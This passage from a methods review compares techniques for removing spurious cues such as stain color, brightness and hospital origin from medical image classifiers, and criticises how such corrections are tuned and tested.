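| P-ClArC | 72.1% / 62.6% | 81.5% / 65.3% | 78.6% / 37.3% | 85.2% / 63.0% |
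| RR-ClArC | 81.3% / 68.7% | 75.1% / 54.9% | 79.6% / 53.6% | 92.4% / 81.0% |
| CFKD | 78.7% / 45.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% | 94.5% / 88.3% | 91.5% / 78.0% |

RR-ClArC did best on symmetric stain color by both measures. On the asymmetric version, neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD raised the average, and DFR, the simplest method, came first by a small margin. RR-ClArC still raised worst-group accuracy there by almost 13 points.

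Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (the two ClArC methods and CFKD) generally beat the other two. I don't think the table supports this for stain color. If we average the two versions, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD all have an average group accuracy between 76.8% and 78.2%. Group DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy, at about 65%, while CFKD has 41%.

The case is much stronger for brightness. CFKD nearly solved both versions, RR-ClArC nearly solved the asymmetric one, and both ClArC methods had a higher average than Group DRO and DFR. P-ClArC worked best right after the first convolutional layer, which makes sense because brightness is a simple cue.

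The setup put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender took the images from the training set so that every method would have the same data. That left 32 images, 8 per group, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. The loss was then close to zero, so the last layer had little to learn.

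CFKD's failure on asymmetric stain color is harder to explain. The generated images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who are not pathologists and could not tell what was wrong with them. CFKD also required the most computation, whereas P-ClArC typically finished retraining in one or two minutes.

### Tuning on two images

Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD by average group accuracy on the 200 biased validation images, which included only two from each minority group. Getting one more minority image right raises the average by 12.5 points, as much as getting 49 more majority images right.

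A network that recognizes only half of each minority group has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. The more settings someone tries, the more likely it is that the best one scored well by luck. For P-ClArC on stain color, the options included 13 positions for the projection, two classes to compute the direction from, two kinds of vector, three ways of summarizing a layer and two ways of assigning the labels. That makes 312 combinations if the search covered them all.

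The brightness data give a rough idea of how large the resulting noise is. Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with labels from the clustering method SpRAy, and for brightness these labels were almost identical to the true ones. Although the two runs were therefore nearly the same, RR-ClArC's average on the symmetric version rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, and P-ClArC's on the asymmetric version fell from 85.2% to 76.2%.

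Differences of seven to nine points can apparently arise by chance, so RR-ClArC's leads on symmetric stain color, 8.7 points over Group DRO and 2.6 over CFKD, may be due to chance too. The large test sets don't reduce this noise, because it comes from choosing the settings and from having only one network per dataset.

RR-ClArC seems especially sensitive to tuning. The search covered penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, small changes in the settings had drastic effects, and settings that worked well on one version of a dataset could fail on the other. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which probably made its results steadier.

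### Missing labels and continuous cues

The ClArC methods, DFR and Group DRO all require labels showing which images have the cue. SpRAy could not supply usable labels for symmetric stain color. On the asymmetric version, its labels were good enough to try, but no method gained more than 2.1 points on average. Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had lower worst-group accuracy than the uncorrected network.

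Reducing a continuous cue to two values also makes the group accuracies less informative. In Squares, the bright group covers every background from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a network misclassifies one class whenever the background is brighter than 0.8, and only then. If brightness is spread evenly, its accuracy on that class in the bright group is 60%, but that average doesn't show that all the errors are on the brightest backgrounds.

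Studies often split a continuous cue into discrete groups because the established methods need them. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) splits patches of tissue into "small" and "large" at a threshold so that it can use a group-based correction.

### Separating the cue from the evidence during training

Another approach is to train the network to store the cue and the evidence separately. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Their network reduces each image to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, have to predict the class, and the other two, z₂, have to predict the cue. Training minimizes

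L = L_cls + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where L_cls is the average of the two classification losses and D measures how strongly z₁ and z₂ depend on each other. The study tried three versions of D: distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It also tried an adversarial method, which trains the network so that a second classifier cannot recover the cue, and rebalancing, which simply shows the network images from the rare groups more often.

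There were three tasks, each with its own cue:

- telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, where the cue was the thickness of the strokes;
- detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where the cue was the patient's sex;
- detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, where the cue was a filter that weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

The filter is a cue with no location in the image. The correlation held in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the test images. The table gives the test AUC, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts from z₁ whether an eye scan was filtered, where 50% is chance.

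| Training | Stroke thickness | Patient sex | Frequency filter | Filter detected from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 53% |
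| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 88% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 96% |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. For stroke thickness and sex, the combination improved AUC by only 0.01 over rebalancing alone. On the frequency filter, it raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, and results varied much less across the five runs. Mutual information without rebalancing did about as well as the combination, but took 76 minutes to train on the eye scans, compared with 10.

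Rebalancing recovered much of the lost performance even though the filter was still easy to detect in z₁. As with RR-ClArC, a cue can remain in the activations and have little effect on the decision.

MMD may have performed poorly because it is zero when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if they are dependent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the penalty would be about zero even though each would completely determine the other.

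How much the corrections helped depended heavily on the strength of the bias. For stroke thickness, they did not help substantially until more than 85% of the images with a given cue value belonged to the matching class. At 98%, the best corrections raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30 for stroke thickness and by 0.40 to 0.50 for the frequency filter. For patient sex, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Testing only one level could therefore make a correction look useless or essential, depending on the level chosen.

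Rebalancing did much better for Müller and Berens than DFR did for Delzer and Bender, although both methods balance the groups. Müller and Berens retrained the whole network and used much larger collections (59,756 eye scans and 100,014 X-rays before subsampling). Eight images are probably too few to represent a group, however often they appear in training.

### Hospital shortcuts in pathology foundation models

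Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested a latent correction on slides from two hospitals in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. They compared five levels of bias, measured as the association between hospital and diagnosis using Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the hospital determines the diagnosis. Every level had the same number of training slides, and hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in the test set. They trained classifiers for four diagnostic tasks on the outputs of six frozen foundation models.

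Performance fell as V rose, usually by a lot. The correction, ComBat, estimates how each hospital shifts and rescales the features, then reverses those changes. Like P-ClArC, it equalizes the hospitals inside the network's activations. ComBat lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, task and classifier and raised it in the other 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. It often helped on lymph-node slides but nearly always lowered the score on one of the breast cancer tasks, by up to 8.5 points.

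The overall score is the area under the curve of accuracy against V, so it can't show whether ComBat failed to remove the shortcut or removed it along with real evidence. A classifier that always scores 75% has the same area as one that falls steadily from 95% to 55%.

### No direct comparison with color randomization

No published test appears to apply both color or style randomization and a latent correction to the same cue in the same kind of network. Delzer and Bender didn't include color augmentation, and neither did Müller and Berens. Carretero and colleagues left out stain normalization to preserve the differences between hospitals.

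*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) explains that it leaves out color jitter because jitter might remove a color bias by itself, and then nobody could tell whether the new method had contributed anything. This is a sensible way to study a method in isolation, but it doesn't show someone with a biased classifier whether the method is better than jitter.

A few studies compare some of these corrections. *StyleAugment* (2021) compares style augmentation with methods for reducing bias, but not with latent projection. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares ordinary augmentation, repeated sampling and generated counterfactuals at three levels of bias, but it doesn't test a latent correction either.

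Results on colored digits allow a rough comparison between papers. Training on grayscale copies gave 73.0% accuracy in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and Pal and colleagues' latent noise gave 71.5% when 90% of the training colors matched the label. The training sets and networks differed, so the 1.5-point gap means little. Still, the results suggest that a complicated latent method has no advantage when one line of code can remove the cue.

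I would expect the same for a pure color cast, but less so for differences between hospitals. Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients as well as their dyes, and some of Delzer and Bender's slides from one hospital have black bars. A direction computed from hospital labels can capture all these differences, whereas stain jitter changes only the color.

### What a sound test needs

Testing a correction requires images in which the cue and the label vary independently. For stain color, one could recolor the same slides by computer or send the same tissue to several laboratories, so that only the staining and scanning change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends such matched acquisitions for improving foundation models, and they would also be useful for testing corrections. Using several strengths of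 tint would avoid reducing a continuous cue to two values.

The training sets should cover several levels of bias, including both extremes. Training with no bias shows how much a correction lowers performance when there is nothing to correct. The drop was about 4 points for Pal and colleagues' method on colored digits. When the cue always matches the label, DFR, Group DRO and rebalancing can't work because some groups are empty, and the ClArC methods have no class from which to compute a direction. CFKD and color jitter can still be used.

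Each level needs several independently trained networks and the same six conditions: no correction, color jitter, grayscale, rebalancing, a latent correction, and jitter combined with the latent correction. Measuring a group's accuracy to within 5 points when it is around 80% takes about 250 validation images from that group. With two images, the standard error is 28 points. A study without that many labeled counterexamples can still choose the settings on a small validation set, but it should then repeat the whole procedure with different validation images and report the spread.

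The results should include both worst-group accuracy and accuracy on clean images, or on images with the usual tint if no image lacks the cue. Worst-group accuracy isn't enough by itself. On symmetric stain color, guessing at random would raise it from 9.2% to 50%, which is more than CFKD achieved. Dreyer and colleagues show the trade-off by plotting accuracy on clean images against accuracy on biased ones for every penalty strength they tried.
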